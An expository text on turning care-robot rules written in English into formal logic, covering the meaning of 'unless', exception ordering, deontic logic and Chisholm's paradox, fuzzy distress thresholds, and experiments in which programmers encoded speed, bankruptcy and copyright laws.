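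Nadathur and Lassiter's *Unless, exceptives, and the pragmatics of conditionals* reports two experiments that tested ordinary speakers on sentences such as "Every student will succeed unless he goofs off". Earlier accounts by Kai von Fintel and Sarah-Jane Leslie treated the "either... or" reading as part of what such sentences mean. Nadathur and Lassiter conclude that "unless" means the same as "if not" and that listeners infer the "either... or" reading. This supports the definition in the formula. But they also think listeners draw this inference more readily from "unless" than from "if not".

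People who approve rules in English can misunderstand what "unless" means in the formal version. In the short version of the curtain rule from Feng and colleagues, the robot opens the curtains within 30 minutes of a request unless the user is underdressed. A carer who approved this rule would probably think it banned the robot from opening them for an underdressed user. In the formal language, the rule requires the robot to open them when someone asks and the user is not underdressed, but it doesn't forbid opening them when the user is underdressed. A robot that opened them for every user would therefore comply. Rule writers can avoid this by always adding "in which case" and saying what the robot should do then.

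Quine's definition also fails if a translator applies it mechanically to a sentence that begins with "no". Nadathur and Lassiter discuss the standard example, "No student will succeed unless he works hard". A similar rule for a robot might be "No resident is filmed unless she consents". Replacing "unless" with "if not" gives "there is no resident of whom it is true that, if she does not consent, she is filmed". The conditional in this sentence is true of anyone who consents, because its first part is then false, so the formula wrongly implies that nobody consents. The translator has to rephrase the rule as "for every resident, if she does not consent, she is not filmed".

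Ziba Assadi and Paola Inverardi, in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, object to the definition for a different reason. "A unless B" is equivalent to an inclusive "A or B", but the translation becomes unclear when there are two exceptions. Suppose the robot must open the curtains unless the user is undressed, unless a builder is at the window. If all three parts are joined with "or", either exception frees the robot from its duty. If the duty is joined to each exception separately and both results are required, the robot is free only when the user is undressed and a builder is at the window. Assadi and Inverardi therefore replace "unless" with "if... then... else", which requires the writer to put the cases in order.

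For the curtain rule, Troquard and colleagues avoid this problem by stating what happens in each exception and using brackets to fix how the conditions are grouped. Replacing "unless" also has a drawback. Getir Yaman and colleagues developed their rule language with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who strongly preferred "unless" because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read. The best compromise is probably to keep "unless" in the text that people approve and also show them the table of cases.

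### Two readings of the exercise rule

Even with "in which case" after every "unless", the same words can have two meanings. Martina De Sanctis and colleagues, who wrote *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, designed rules for a robot that guides patients with diabetes through physical training, and built a system to apply them while the robot runs. In one rule, if the patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The rule has three exceptions, in this order:

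- If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages her.
- If it has already encouraged her, it asks on its screen how she wants to go on.
- If the exercises have caused her physical problems, it tells her that the session is suspended and alerts a nurse.

The order of the exceptions matters, but English does not settle how. Each exception could be an exception to the one before it, so that it counts only if all the earlier ones hold as well. Or each could be an exception to everything before it, so that the last true one always wins. For a patient who has stopped exercising, the two readings give these results:

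| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem? | If later exceptions need the earlier ones | If the last true exception wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next exercise | Next exercise |
| No | No | Yes | Next exercise | Stop, alert nurse |
| No | Yes | No | Next exercise | Ask the patient |
| No | Yes | Yes | Next exercise | Stop, alert nurse |
| Yes | No | No | Encourage | Encourage |
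| Yes | No | Yes | Encourage | Stop, alert nurse |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask the patient | Ask the patient |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Stop, alert nurse | Stop, alert nurse |

The two readings give different results in half the cases. If a later exception applies only when the earlier ones do, the robot shows the next exercise to a patient who finishes every repetition but hurts her knee, and it encourages a patient who stops early because of her knee. If the last true exception takes precedence, the session stops for both patients.

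The second reading handles one case worse, although it looks safer. A patient who slows down, receives encouragement and then finishes every repetition should move on to the next exercise. If the last true exception takes priority, the robot instead asks her how she wants to go on, only because it encouraged her earlier. So the exception for encouragement makes sense as an exception to the one before it, while the exception for physical problems should override everything. No single reading gives both results, so it would be better to make the physical problem a separate rule with priority over this one.

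Published work is divided on how to read these rules, sometimes within a single paper. Troquard and colleagues adopt the reading in which a later exception applies only if the earlier ones are also true, but they mention in a footnote another placement of the brackets, which produces the other reading. Calinescu and colleagues have the robot follow the "outermost" exception, which appears to mean that the last true one applies. De Sanctis and colleagues write that the last exception takes priority over the others, but the earlier exceptions are also true in both of their worked examples, so the examples fit either reading. Their code follows the first reading, because it reaches the nurse only if the patient did too few repetitions and has already been encouraged.

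They chose this order because they wanted the robot to respond in proportion and to distinguish a patient who has briefly lost motivation from one who has a physical problem, without interrupting sessions needlessly. They also acknowledge that severe physical problems belong in the robot's main program, outside these rules. This makes sense for a patient who collapses, since an emergency response should not depend on how many repetitions she managed. But it does not help the patient with the sore knee, whose problem may not be severe. A nurse who had read the English rule would reasonably expect the robot to call her in that case.

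A team cannot discover this ambiguity by testing its method on the curtain rule, because the robot does the same thing under both readings. The readings differ only when a user is dressed and highly distressed. The robot then opens the curtains under either reading, following the basic rule in one and the distress exception in the other.

Getir Yaman and colleagues let writers put curly brackets around the part of a rule that an exception applies to. This solves the technical problem, as long as somebody asks the people who wrote the rule where the brackets should go. Troquard and colleagues leave it to the engineer to detect any remaining ambiguity in the wording. An engineer can safely do this for "tells", which has only one sensible interpretation, but nurses and patients should decide whether to stop the session for an injured patient.

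### Other ordinary words with more than one semantics

"Must" and "before" need the same care. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) defines the meaning of a norm as the set of all courses of events that comply with it. Its main definition of "must" requires an agent to do something at least once, though it notes that a variant could require it at all times. A robot that must check on a sleeping resident could satisfy the main definition by looking in once at midnight, but the variant would require it to stay by the bed until morning.

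One formal definition of "before" compares the times of two actions only if both take place. Suppose a norm says that a robot must ask permission before it dresses someone. Under this definition, a robot that asks afterwards breaks the norm, but one that never asks complies with it, because there are no two times to compare. The designers would have to add a separate norm that the robot must ask. A carer told to ask before dressing a resident would not need this second norm, because she would already understand that she has to ask.

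The translator also has to decide when the robot checks for an exception. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a rule about examining a patient, with an exception that applies if the patient is stressed when the rule is triggered. If the curtain rule worked the same way, it would miss a user who asks calmly and becomes distressed when the robot refuses. The curtains would stay shut until she asked again, even though the distress exception is for users like her.

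### What different logics can express

**Classical logic**, the ordinary logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", is enough for the curtain formula. It also has the advantage of good existing software. Troquard and colleagues prove that working out what follows from a set of these rules is hard in the worst case, but the curtain rule has only six letters, each true or false, and a computer can check all 64 combinations instantly.

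In classical logic, each obligation is just another letter, so *o* and *n* do not conflict by default. A formula in which the robot must open the curtains and must keep them shut is consistent unless someone adds that the two cannot both hold. De Sanctis and colleagues do this for a door in the training room, by declaring separately that the robot can never have to open it and close it at the same time. Single letters are also awkward when a rule relates several people. Troquard and colleagues therefore use a language with variables that stand for people in another of their examples, where a visitor to a public office can let a blind visitor behind her go first.

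Another limit of classical logic is that new information never cancels a conclusion. If it follows from the user's request and the user being dressed that the robot must open the curtains, it still follows after the robot notices a builder outside. To add an exception for builders, someone has to change the conditions in the existing formula.

**Defeasible logics** allow exceptions directly. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) lists what such a theory contains: facts, strict rules, defeasible rules that hold only by default, defeaters, and a ranking that determines which rule wins when two conflict. The curtain rule could become three default rules:

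1. If the user asks, open the curtains.
2. If she asks and is undressed, keep them shut and say why.
3. If she asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, open them.

The third rule outranks the second, and the second outranks the first. To deal with builders, the team adds a fourth rule and gives it a place in the ranking, without changing the other three. Since the ranking is part of the theory, the team has to decide openly whether distress or scaffolding matters more.

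In these logics, a "defeater" is narrower than an exception in a SLEEC rule because it can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. This suits the case of the bullying visitor, who makes the user's request unreliable. The robot should no longer conclude that it must open the curtains, but it has no reason to conclude that it must keep them shut. Basic defeasible logic has no notion of obligation, but the survey *Literature Review* (2019) describes an extension by Guido Governatori and Duy Hoang Pham that adds one for use in contracts.

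**Deontic logic** includes "ought" in its language. Tomic and colleagues attribute its popularity among computer scientists to the need to describe behaviour that is forbidden but still possible. Suppose *p* means "the robot opens the curtains" and a specification contains the plain rule *a* ∧ *d* → *p*. If *a* and *d* hold and the robot fails to open the curtains, its behaviour contradicts the specification, and no sensible conclusions can be drawn. If the specification contains only the claim that the robot ought to open them, the failure is consistent with it and can be reasoned about within the logic. Troquard and colleagues get part of this benefit by using a symbol, *o*, that stands for the obligation rather than the action.

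**Timed languages** can express deadlines. The curtain formula has no deadline, so a robot that always meant to open the curtains later would never break it. Getir Yaman and colleagues use a notation in which an event called "tock" marks each passing second. They chose it over first-order logic, which adds "every" and "some" to classical logic, because they could not have used first-order logic with a model checker to verify that a robot complies. Temporal logics would have supported that verification but not checks for conflicts within the rules. The choice depends heavily on the task. Feng and colleagues, for example, chose an extended first-order logic to find faults in rules.

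In Getir Yaman and colleagues' language, every prohibition needs a time limit, since otherwise it would disable the action permanently. In English, the curtain rule is that the robot must not open the curtains while the user is undressed. A translator has to turn this into a ban lasting a set number of seconds, and then decide what happens if the user is still undressed when the ban ends.

### Chisholm's paradox

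Standard deontic logic, the simplest version, has a well-known fault. In 1963, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described four sentences that are plainly consistent but become contradictory in this logic. A version for a care robot goes like this:

1. The robot ought to go to a resident who has called for help.
2. It ought to be that, if the robot goes, it tells her it is coming.
3. If the robot does not go, it ought not to tell her it is coming.
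4. The robot does not go.

Perhaps the robot's battery is flat. This is an ordinary situation, and the resident needs the third sentence because a false promise of help might stop her from calling anyone else.

Let *g* stand for "the robot goes" and *t* for "the robot tells her it is coming". The natural translation is:

1. Ought(*g*)
2. Ought(*g* → *t*)
3. ¬*g* → Ought(¬*t*)
4. ¬*g*

In standard deontic logic, if it ought to be that *g*, and it ought to be that *g* → *t*, then it ought to be that *t*. So the first two lines give Ought(*t*), and the last two give Ought(¬*t*) by ordinary reasoning. In this logic nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden, so the four lines contradict each other.

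Changing the translation does not help. If the second line becomes *g* → Ought(*t*), it follows from the fourth, because a conditional with a false first part is true. The fourth line would also imply that if the robot goes, it ought to start a fire. If the third line becomes Ought(¬*g* → ¬*t*), it follows from the first, because any conditional that begins "if the robot does not go" is true in a world where it goes. In English, none of the four sentences follows from the others, so each of these translations loses part of the meaning.

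The paradox matters for robots because they will often fail to do what they ought to do, and their designers need rules for what a robot should do after it fails. Many deontic logicians now treat a conditional duty as a single unit, "*t* ought to be the case given *g*", instead of building it from "ought" and the ordinary if-then arrow. This removes the contradiction, but the logic needs further principles to determine when a conditional duty becomes an actual one.

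Timed languages offer a more limited remedy. Getir Yaman and colleagues have a rule for a firefighting drone that must sound an alarm within two seconds of starting to film near a person, and must go home if it misses that deadline. The second duty begins only after the deadline has passed, so the drone never has both duties at once. This does not work for the resident, because the robot has to decide, before its deadline for arriving has passed, whether to tell her it is coming.

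A designer could also treat each obligation as a single letter, in the style of Troquard and colleagues, and write the second of the four sentences as *g* → Ought(*t*). A robot that stays where it is then has a duty to go and a duty not to say that it is coming, without contradiction. This is adequate for choosing what to say. But once the robot has failed to go, the second sentence no longer shows what proper conduct would have been, which an investigator might want to know.

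### Words that no definition settles

All these languages treat "dressed" and "highly distressed" as either true or false. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most everyday concepts have "open texture", meaning that however carefully people define them, a case may turn up that nobody foresaw. One of his examples was a creature that looks like a cat but grows to a gigantic size. He distinguished open texture from vagueness, which people can reduce by making a definition more precise.

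The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to rules. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart thought that rule-makers cannot foresee every case and so have not fully settled what they want. When a case like the toy car comes up, someone has to weigh the peace of the park against the children's enjoyment and decide.

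"Highly distressed" is both vague and open-textured, and a robot needs a sensor and a threshold for it. Assadi and Inverardi's *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. The robot calculates how well the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature each fit labels such as "low", "medium" and "high". Rules then link combinations of these labels to levels of distress, which have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The robot averages these values, giving more weight to the rules that fit the readings better. If the result is above 0.6, the user counts as highly distressed and the robot opens the curtains.

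Suppose the readings fit "medium distress" with a weight of 0.55 and "high distress" with a weight of 0.45. The score is 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635, the same as in Assadi and Inverardi's illustration. They justify the threshold by saying that "high" dominates above 0.6. But by their formula, when the readings fit only "medium" and "high", the score passes 0.6 once more than a third of the weight is on "high". In this example, the robot opens the curtains even though most of the weight is on "medium".

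They treat "dressed" similarly, except that the user chooses the numbers. In their example, a top scores 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a nightgown or robe 0.8 and a dress 1. The user counts as dressed when the total reaches 0.8, so a shirt with trousers is enough but a shirt with socks is not. Letting the user set these values is a good idea, since it is her privacy. But the list has no entry for a blanket, which is the kind of gap Waismann had in mind.

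The distress score has gaps of this kind too. A user with a fever may have a high temperature and a fast pulse but feel quite calm. Another may be terrified while her heart medicine keeps her pulse low. Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest inferring distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. This would probably catch some of these cases and miss others, such as a user whose face is partly paralysed by a stroke. A finer scale would not help any of these users. Fuzzy logic deals with vagueness by allowing degrees, but the curtains still have to open or stay shut, so users who score 0.59 and 0.61 get opposite treatment.

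Assadi and Inverardi give no figures for how often their score is right, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose undressed users ask for the curtains 200 times, and are highly distressed on 20 of those occasions. Moving the threshold has this effect:

| Threshold | Distressed users refused (out of 20) | Other users exposed (out of 180) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 45 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 5 |

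With a threshold of 0.6, the robot judges 80% of the distressed users and 90% of the others correctly. Yet it is mistaken in 18 of the 34 cases where it opens the curtains on grounds of distress, because so few users are highly distressed.

An engineer who wanted the fewest errors would choose 0.7, which gives 14, compared with 22 at 0.6 and 46 at 0.5. That assumes both errors are equally bad. If refusing a distressed user is *k* times as bad as exposing one who is not, the weighted total is *k* + 45 at 0.5, 4*k* + 18 at 0.6 and 9*k* + 5 at 0.7. The best threshold is then 0.7 if *k* is below 2.6, 0.6 if it is between 2.6 and 9, and 0.5 if it is above 9. As with mistakes about clothing, the rule's authors have to choose, and they may disagree about *k* even though they all approved the same sentence.

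The rule's designers could also have the robot offer the user a blanket and then open the curtains in the uncertain range between 0.5 and 0.7, which would make both errors less serious. The robot could also record each time it refused a user who kept asking, so that the designers find out which cases they missed.

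## What happened when people turned written rules into code

Troquard and colleagues translated the curtain rule in small steps and published each one. Programmers often take less care when they turn rules into software. They read the text, decide what it must mean and write the code. In a few experiments, researchers have given several people the same text and compared the programs they wrote. The texts were a speed limit, part of a bankruptcy law and part of a copyright law. None of the experiments involved a robot, so some of the results apply to a care home better than others.

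### Fifty-two programmers and a speed limit

In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* at a conference on robots and the law. They had asked 52 third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point to write programs that issue speeding tickets. All the students used the same data: the speeds a Toyota Prius recorded on an hour-long commute and a list of speed limits for the route. They had two weeks and worked alone.

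The groups received different instructions. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the first group had to implement "the letter of the law". The second, it seems, had to implement the law's intent. The third received a carefully written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had reviewed, along with a spoken briefing to clarify it.

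Some of the programs issued no tickets. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, reports that another issued a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. The results differed because the programmers had made different assumptions about matters the law leaves open, such as whether a long stretch of speeding is one offence or many, and not because anyone had miscalculated.

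Suppose, for example, that the limit is 55 miles per hour and the sensor records the car's speed every second. A driver goes 57 for two minutes, slows to 54 for five seconds, and then goes 63 for half a minute.

| What the programmer counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above the limit | 150 |
| Every unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
| The same, but ignoring dips shorter than ten seconds | 1 |
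| Every unbroken stretch more than 5 mph above the limit | 1 |
| Every unbroken stretch more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 |

The third and fourth programs issue the same number of tickets, but one penalizes the driver for the whole episode and the other only for the last half-minute. Comparing totals would miss this difference.

The law does not specify which of these interpretations is correct because it never needed to. A police officer with a speed gun measures a car's speed once or twice and usually lets the driver off for a few miles per hour over the limit. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that legislators wrote such laws implicitly assuming leniency and discretion, which disappear when a machine enforces the laws perfectly. The Prius illustrated the problem when it went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set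 exactly at the limit.

After the experiment, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that they all said no, except for one who would agree if she could write in a secret exception for herself. Their answers show that programmers can finish a job as instructed while knowing that they would not want to live with the result. The answers don't prove that the programmers misread the law, since people may dislike perfect enforcement even when the code interprets the law correctly. A robotics team could similarly ask its engineers whether they would want this robot, with this code, to dress them.

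Robots have almost the same problem with repeated readings. Where a carer notices that a user is upset, a robot receives a stream of distress scores, perhaps several a second, and one may cross the threshold because the user coughed. If she asks for the curtains to be opened three times in a minute, the robot may treat this as one request or three, and explain its refusal once or each time. The English curtain rule covers none of this. Unlike a ticket, which a court can cancel, the exposure of an undressed user at the window can't be undone.

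The third group matters most for the order of work. Shay and colleagues found that the specification reduced the differences between programs but did not eliminate them. This is fair evidence that programmers agree more when someone has settled a rule's meaning in prose before they start. But the third group also had a spoken briefing, and the researchers wrote its specification, so the experiment does not show that programmers or drivers could have written one as good. It also measured only whether the programmers agreed, not whether they interpreted the rule well.

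All three groups began with an everyday rule, since everybody knows what a speed limit is, but having that rule was not enough. The third group also had a text with answers that a programmer would otherwise have had to guess. Shay and colleagues similarly warned against leaving the coding of laws to outside contractors, because details that look minor need a decision from someone entitled to make rules. They also wanted the code to be open to inspection.

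### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy law

*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested whether programmers misread rules less when they work with someone who has legal training. Five computer scientists worked alone, eight worked in pairs, and six each worked with a law student who had professional legal experience, making fifteen teams. The researchers recorded the teams' screens and conversations, so the study gives unusual detail about how the mistakes arose.

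Each team received a short excerpt from the United States Bankruptcy Code. Bankruptcy cancels many debts, but the excerpt lists three kinds that survive it:

- debts for fraud and similar wrongs
- child support and alimony
- student loans, unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship" to the debtor and the debtor's dependents

The team had to build a web page that asks a user some questions and predicts whether the excerpt applies. Participants could look things up online, and all finished within the five hours allowed.

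No court disputes that the three kinds of debt are separate, so a person who owes money for fraud and also has a student loan needs an answer about each. Thirteen of the fifteen tools got this wrong, even though many scholars consider rules this clear safe to automate. The error appeared in eight of the nine tools that computer scientists built without a lawyer and in five of the six built by teams that included a law student.

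A common fault was code that stopped checking after the first rule that applied. Suppose a tool checks for debts from fraud, then child support, then student loans, and returns a result as soon as it finds one. A user may have any combination of the three, including none, which makes eight possibilities. The tool's advice is incomplete in the four where the user has more than one kind of debt, and a team that tests one kind at a time will miss the fault.

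Some computer scientists misunderstood the law more seriously. Several teams concluded that someone guilty of fraud could escape the debt by taking out a student loan. One pair thought this seemed wrong but decided that it followed from the text. The computer scientists spent a median of about seven minutes researching the law, compared with 31 minutes for the law students. Many of the computer scientists thought they could encode the text without understanding the reasons behind it.

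### Why the law students did not prevent the errors

The law students said nothing incorrect when they discussed the law directly. Most of the trouble came when they tried to convey their understanding to their teammates. After spoken explanations failed, five of the six mixed teams wrote an intermediate document, usually an outline of questions with instructions for each answer. Many of these outlines left unclear whether a "yes" ended the questions or led to the next one. One law student drew a flowchart that stopped as soon as a user reported a debt for fraud.

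The computer scientists then deferred to the document, sometimes even when their partners corrected it aloud. One law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question. His partner replied that any problem must be in the written questions, and they left the tool as it was. Half of the law students took no part in testing.

The statute was written first, and a court would have given it authority over the outline. During the work, however, the outline took precedence, although nobody had decided that it should. The same could easily happen when a nurse sketches the curtain rule on paper for a programmer. A table of cases like the one for the curtain formula would avoid the gaps that spoiled the outlines. The team would also have to agree beforehand that the nurse can overrule the table.

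Only two teams built a tool with the correct structure. One was a pair of computer scientists. One of them thought that the parts of the excerpt depended on each other, until the other found an explanation by a consumer law centre and used it to change their mind. The other team had a law student who read court decisions aloud, asked how the code worked, and eventually wrote instructions in a form close to code. Both teams argued about or explained the meaning more than most, but they did so while building the tool. Their success therefore supports going back and forth between the informal work and the code at least as much as finishing the informal work first.

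Two successes are too few to establish a cause or to show whether law students help a little. One success in six and one in nine are compatible with a modest benefit, no benefit or some harm. The study does show that involving an expert does not guarantee a correct translation.

### Making a vague phrase stricter

"Undue hardship" has the kind of open texture that Waismann and Hart described, and judges have developed two different tests for it. The teams dealt with the phrase in five ways:

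| What the tool did with "undue hardship" | Computer scientists only | With a law student |
|---|---|---|
| Left it out, so that no student loan could be cancelled | 1 | 0 |
| Left the user to interpret it | 6 | 0 |
| Borrowed a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Used the judges' tests, but made them stricter | 0 | 5 |
| Sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

All the law students recognised that the phrase was ambiguous, while none of the teams without a law student did. But the law students believed that a computer needs sharp categories, so they made the judges' tests sharper, which also made them harsher. Several replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the official poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above it. One team asked whether the user would be unable to afford food, water or minimal necessities. Judges have been more generous, allowing debtors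 the cost of a television or a pet.

This may be the study's most useful finding for robots, because the people who understood the rule best were the ones who distorted it. A nurse who hears that the robot needs a number for "highly distressed" might suggest a pulse above 120, even though she would open the curtains for a woman who was crying quietly with a pulse of 85. Her number would be easy to code and would have a nurse's approval. Asking her to judge descriptions of a dozen users before anyone mentions a number would expose the problem.

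Escher and colleagues suspect that translating rules into code may generally make them stricter, but they leave this for further research. A vague standard could in principle become too lenient. For the curtain rule, it is unclear which threshold for distress would be stricter, since a high one protects privacy and a low one protects autonomy.

### How confident the teams were

When asked about the finished tool, sixteen of the nineteen computer scientists and four of the six law students said they would put it on a website that gives legal advice to the public. Fifteen of the computer scientists, but none of the law students, said that court clerks without legal training could use it to decide cases, with its output recorded as the official result.

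Thirteen of the fifteen tools were faulty, so the computer scientists' confidence was a poor guide to quality. Many thought the only problem left could be a bug, which testing would find. Two computer scientists who had discussed the law at length with their partners refused to let the tool decide cases, and one of them belonged to the mixed team that had got the structure right. A robotics team should therefore not take a programmer's word that a rule works, particularly if the programmer has never talked to the people who wrote the rule.

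The participants were students doing a few hours of paid work, and the researchers did not require them to follow professional testing practices. Escher and colleagues compare these conditions to volunteer projects and weekend coding events, and warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and long schedules. A manufacturer of care robots would probably catch the tool that stops at the first "yes", but would be less likely to catch the pulse of 120, which a nurse approved.

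### How far independent versions agreed

Two experiments with Australia's Copyright Act measured how closely people agree when they encode the same text separately. In the first, in late 2020, three research assistants with legal training translated parts of the Act into a defeasible logic with added symbols for "ought" and "may". They worked entirely apart for the first week. At the start of the second week, they met for two hours and agreed on a list of basic terms, which are simple statements that are true or false, like the letters in the curtain formula. They then worked separately on different sections.

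The researchers measured similarity by dividing the number of terms two people shared by the average number of terms the two had used. If one person used 40 terms, another used 60, and they shared 20, the similarity was 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. The researchers did the same for whole rules.

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) reports a second experiment on much the same sections and compares the results. Eight students from a university in Dhaka took part, in two groups of four. They learned a fixed procedure: find the subject, verb and object of each statement, identify what is obligatory or permitted, put the provision into "if... then" form, and only then write the logic. They practised on some sections while the researchers monitored them, then encoded others without help.

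In both experiments, the researchers measured similarity twice, first on the text as people had written it and then after removing differences that did not affect the meaning, such as the spelling of names.

| Experiment and conditions | Terms, as written | Terms, tidied | Rules, as written | Rules, tidied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, no contact | 4% | 40% | 0% | 17% |
| 2020, after agreeing on terms | 58% | 85% | 1% | 39% |
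| 2025, trained and monitored | 89% | 98% | 87% | 97% |
| 2025, trained but working without help | 47% | 58% | 18% | 38% |

The figure of 4% exaggerates the disagreement, since tidying the names raised it to 40%. The rise to 58% after the meeting is unsurprising, because the participants had just written a shared list of terms and could consult it as they worked. The figures for rules are more informative, since fewer than two rules in five matched even with an agreed vocabulary and tidied text.

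Some of the remaining differences were harmless. "If A or B, then C" means the same as "if A, then C" together with "if B, then C", but a program that compares text counts them as different. Others affected the legal meaning. One person in the 2020 experiment treated "research or study" as a single term, although an Australian court has considered research and study separately. Another encoded the matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider but left out the obligation to consider them.

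The table is weak evidence that agreeing on terms, or working under supervision, produces agreement on rules, because the participants had help with some sections and encoded different ones alone. In both experiments, they had help with sections 31, 32 and 36, which set out what copyright is and what infringes it. They worked without help on sections 40 to 42, which contain exceptions for purposes such as research, criticism and news reporting. The exceptions may simply be harder to encode, which could explain much of the difference in agreement. Practice does not explain it, since the sections with help came second in 2020 and first in 2025. To separate the effect of help from that of difficulty, half of the participants should have had help with the exceptions instead.

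The participants in the 2020 meeting also settled only their vocabulary, without discussing what the law means. A robotics team could similarly agree to use *d* for "dressed" without discussing whether a person in a dressing gown counts. A shared vocabulary lets several people work on one set of rules, but they can still disagree about whom *d* covers, and comparing their formulas would not reveal the disagreement.

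### How people read rules when nobody is coding

The programmers who issued a ticket for every reading followed the letter, or literal wording, of the law. *The letter versus the spirit of the law* gives the example of parking without a permit in a space reserved for disabled people, which is illegal whatever the driver's health. Psychologists have found that ordinary readers follow the letter only some of the time, so a literal program may not match what people thought they had approved.

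In *Moral appraisals guide intuitive legal determinations* (2023), Brian Flanagan and colleagues ran six experiments with 2,473 participants, mostly online workers and some law students. Participants read short stories about a person and a written rule, and decided whether the person had broken it. The researchers varied morally relevant details, such as whether the rule had a good purpose, whether the act turned out badly and what the person knew. These details changed people's verdicts, even where the rule's wording gave a clear answer. The effect was stronger when people had to answer quickly and weaker when they had to wait and think.

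In *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (2022), Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues asked people in 15 countries to judge acts that broke a rule's wording but not its purpose, or its purpose but not its wording. The wording mattered more overall, but how much more varied considerably between countries. Legal experts kept closer to the wording than other people did. In a further experiment, pairs of players who were rewarded for giving the same answer but couldn't talk to each other also moved towards the literal reading.

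That last result suggests that programmers who read rules literally have good reason to do so. When they must guess how others will read a rule and cannot ask, it makes sense to rely on the wording, because everyone shares it. Getting a program that respects the rule's purpose then requires letting programmers ask, or stating the purpose in the rule before they see it.

Care home staff who approve the curtain rule may be approving something different from what it literally requires. Suppose a user in swimming trunks, on his way to the pool, asks the robot to open the curtains. Some carers will say he is not really undressed, because they can see that opening them would do no harm. A team can find such cases by asking two questions about each example: whether opening the curtains would break the rule as written, and whether the robot should open them. If the answers conflict, the wording needs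 to change before anyone turns it into code. Readers should also have time to think, since in a hurry they are likely to answer the second question when asked the first. A supplier that sells the same robot in several countries cannot assume that people everywhere will read a faithful translation of the English rule in the same way.

Participants in these experiments judged completed acts against existing rules. Nobody wrote any code, so the experiments provide no evidence about coding. People may read a rule more or less literally when they know that a machine will carry it out.

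### Testing the order directly

In all the coding experiments, participants started with a rule written in ordinary language, such as a speed limit or a bankruptcy law. Nobody derived the rule from a formal theory, so the results cannot show that starting from rules works better than starting from theory. They only help answer whether people who already have a written rule should work out its meaning together before they encode it.

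Answering that question directly would require comparing teams that settle the meaning first with teams that do not. The third group in the speed-limit experiment comes closest, but it was given a meaning that others had settled. In the bankruptcy study, the researchers varied who was on the team and let participants choose the order of work. The copyright experiments varied the preparation, but they also varied the sections at the same time.

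A direct test for robots would not be hard to design. Researchers could give every team the same everyday rules for a care robot, the same total time, and access to the same carers and residents. Half the teams, chosen at random, would have to agree with these people on what the rules mean before writing any code. The other half would write code first and consult them afterwards. A separate panel of residents and carers would decide in advance what the robot should do in, say, fifty situations, and the researchers would score each program against those decisions. Without the equal time limit, the teams that talked first might do better only because they had longer to think.

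Such a study would need more teams than any of these experiments had, except the one on speed limits. Suppose that 87% of teams normally produce a faulty program, as in the bankruptcy study, and that settling the meaning first would cut this to 50%. By the standard formula, a four-in-five chance of detecting that improvement would require roughly 25 teams in each group. Detecting a smaller improvement would take many more teams. The panel's verdicts would also have to cover awkward cases, such as the user in a dressing gown, because teams working in either order would probably do well on the easy ones.

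## Checking the formal rules and returning faults to their authors

Once a team has translated its everyday rules into a formal language, software can search for situations in which the rules require something impossible or permit something harmful, but it cannot determine how to fix these faults. Many repairs are moral decisions that the people who wrote the rules should make, and Calinescu and colleagues have designed a process that sends the faults back to them.

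### Five stages and the ways back

The stages run as follows:

1. The team lists what the robot can sense and do.
2. Experts and people affected by the robot write its rules, much as Townsend and colleagues did for the curtains, and put them into the structured "when... then... unless" language.
3. Software checks the rules for faults, and the team repairs them together with the people concerned.
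4. Engineers build the rules into the robot, both in the examples it learns from and in guardrails that constrain it while it runs.
5. Software checks a model of the robot's design against the rules.

A problem at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. A rule may need a sensor that the robot lacks, which reopens the first stage. In the last stage, the fault may lie in the design. Calinescu and colleagues imagine engineers who accidentally design a care robot to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checking software finds a run in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the errand and two more to establish that she wants help, so it calls after five minutes when the rule allows four. The engineers keep the rule and have to change the design.

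If going back does not solve the problem, the team cancels the robot. The reason may be disagreement, missing technology or, as Calinescu and colleagues mention, that the robot is no longer useful without the capabilities people objected to. They count cancellation as a good outcome because it keeps a robot that would violate people's norms out of use. Without that option, a team would be under pressure to accept whatever rules the existing hardware can follow.

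### Kinds of fault

Feng and colleagues define the faults that software can look for in the third stage. Most of the examples in this table come from their rules for a dressing robot:

| Fault | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in every case | Whenever the rule applies, the robot has to break some rule | "Open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request" and "Do not open them for 40 minutes after a request" |
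| Conflict in some situations | The robot has to break a rule only in certain circumstances | A ban on calling for help after a fall, when a fire starts |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule would not change what the robot may do | "Open within 30 minutes of a request", when other rules make the robot signal at once and open within 20 minutes of the signal |
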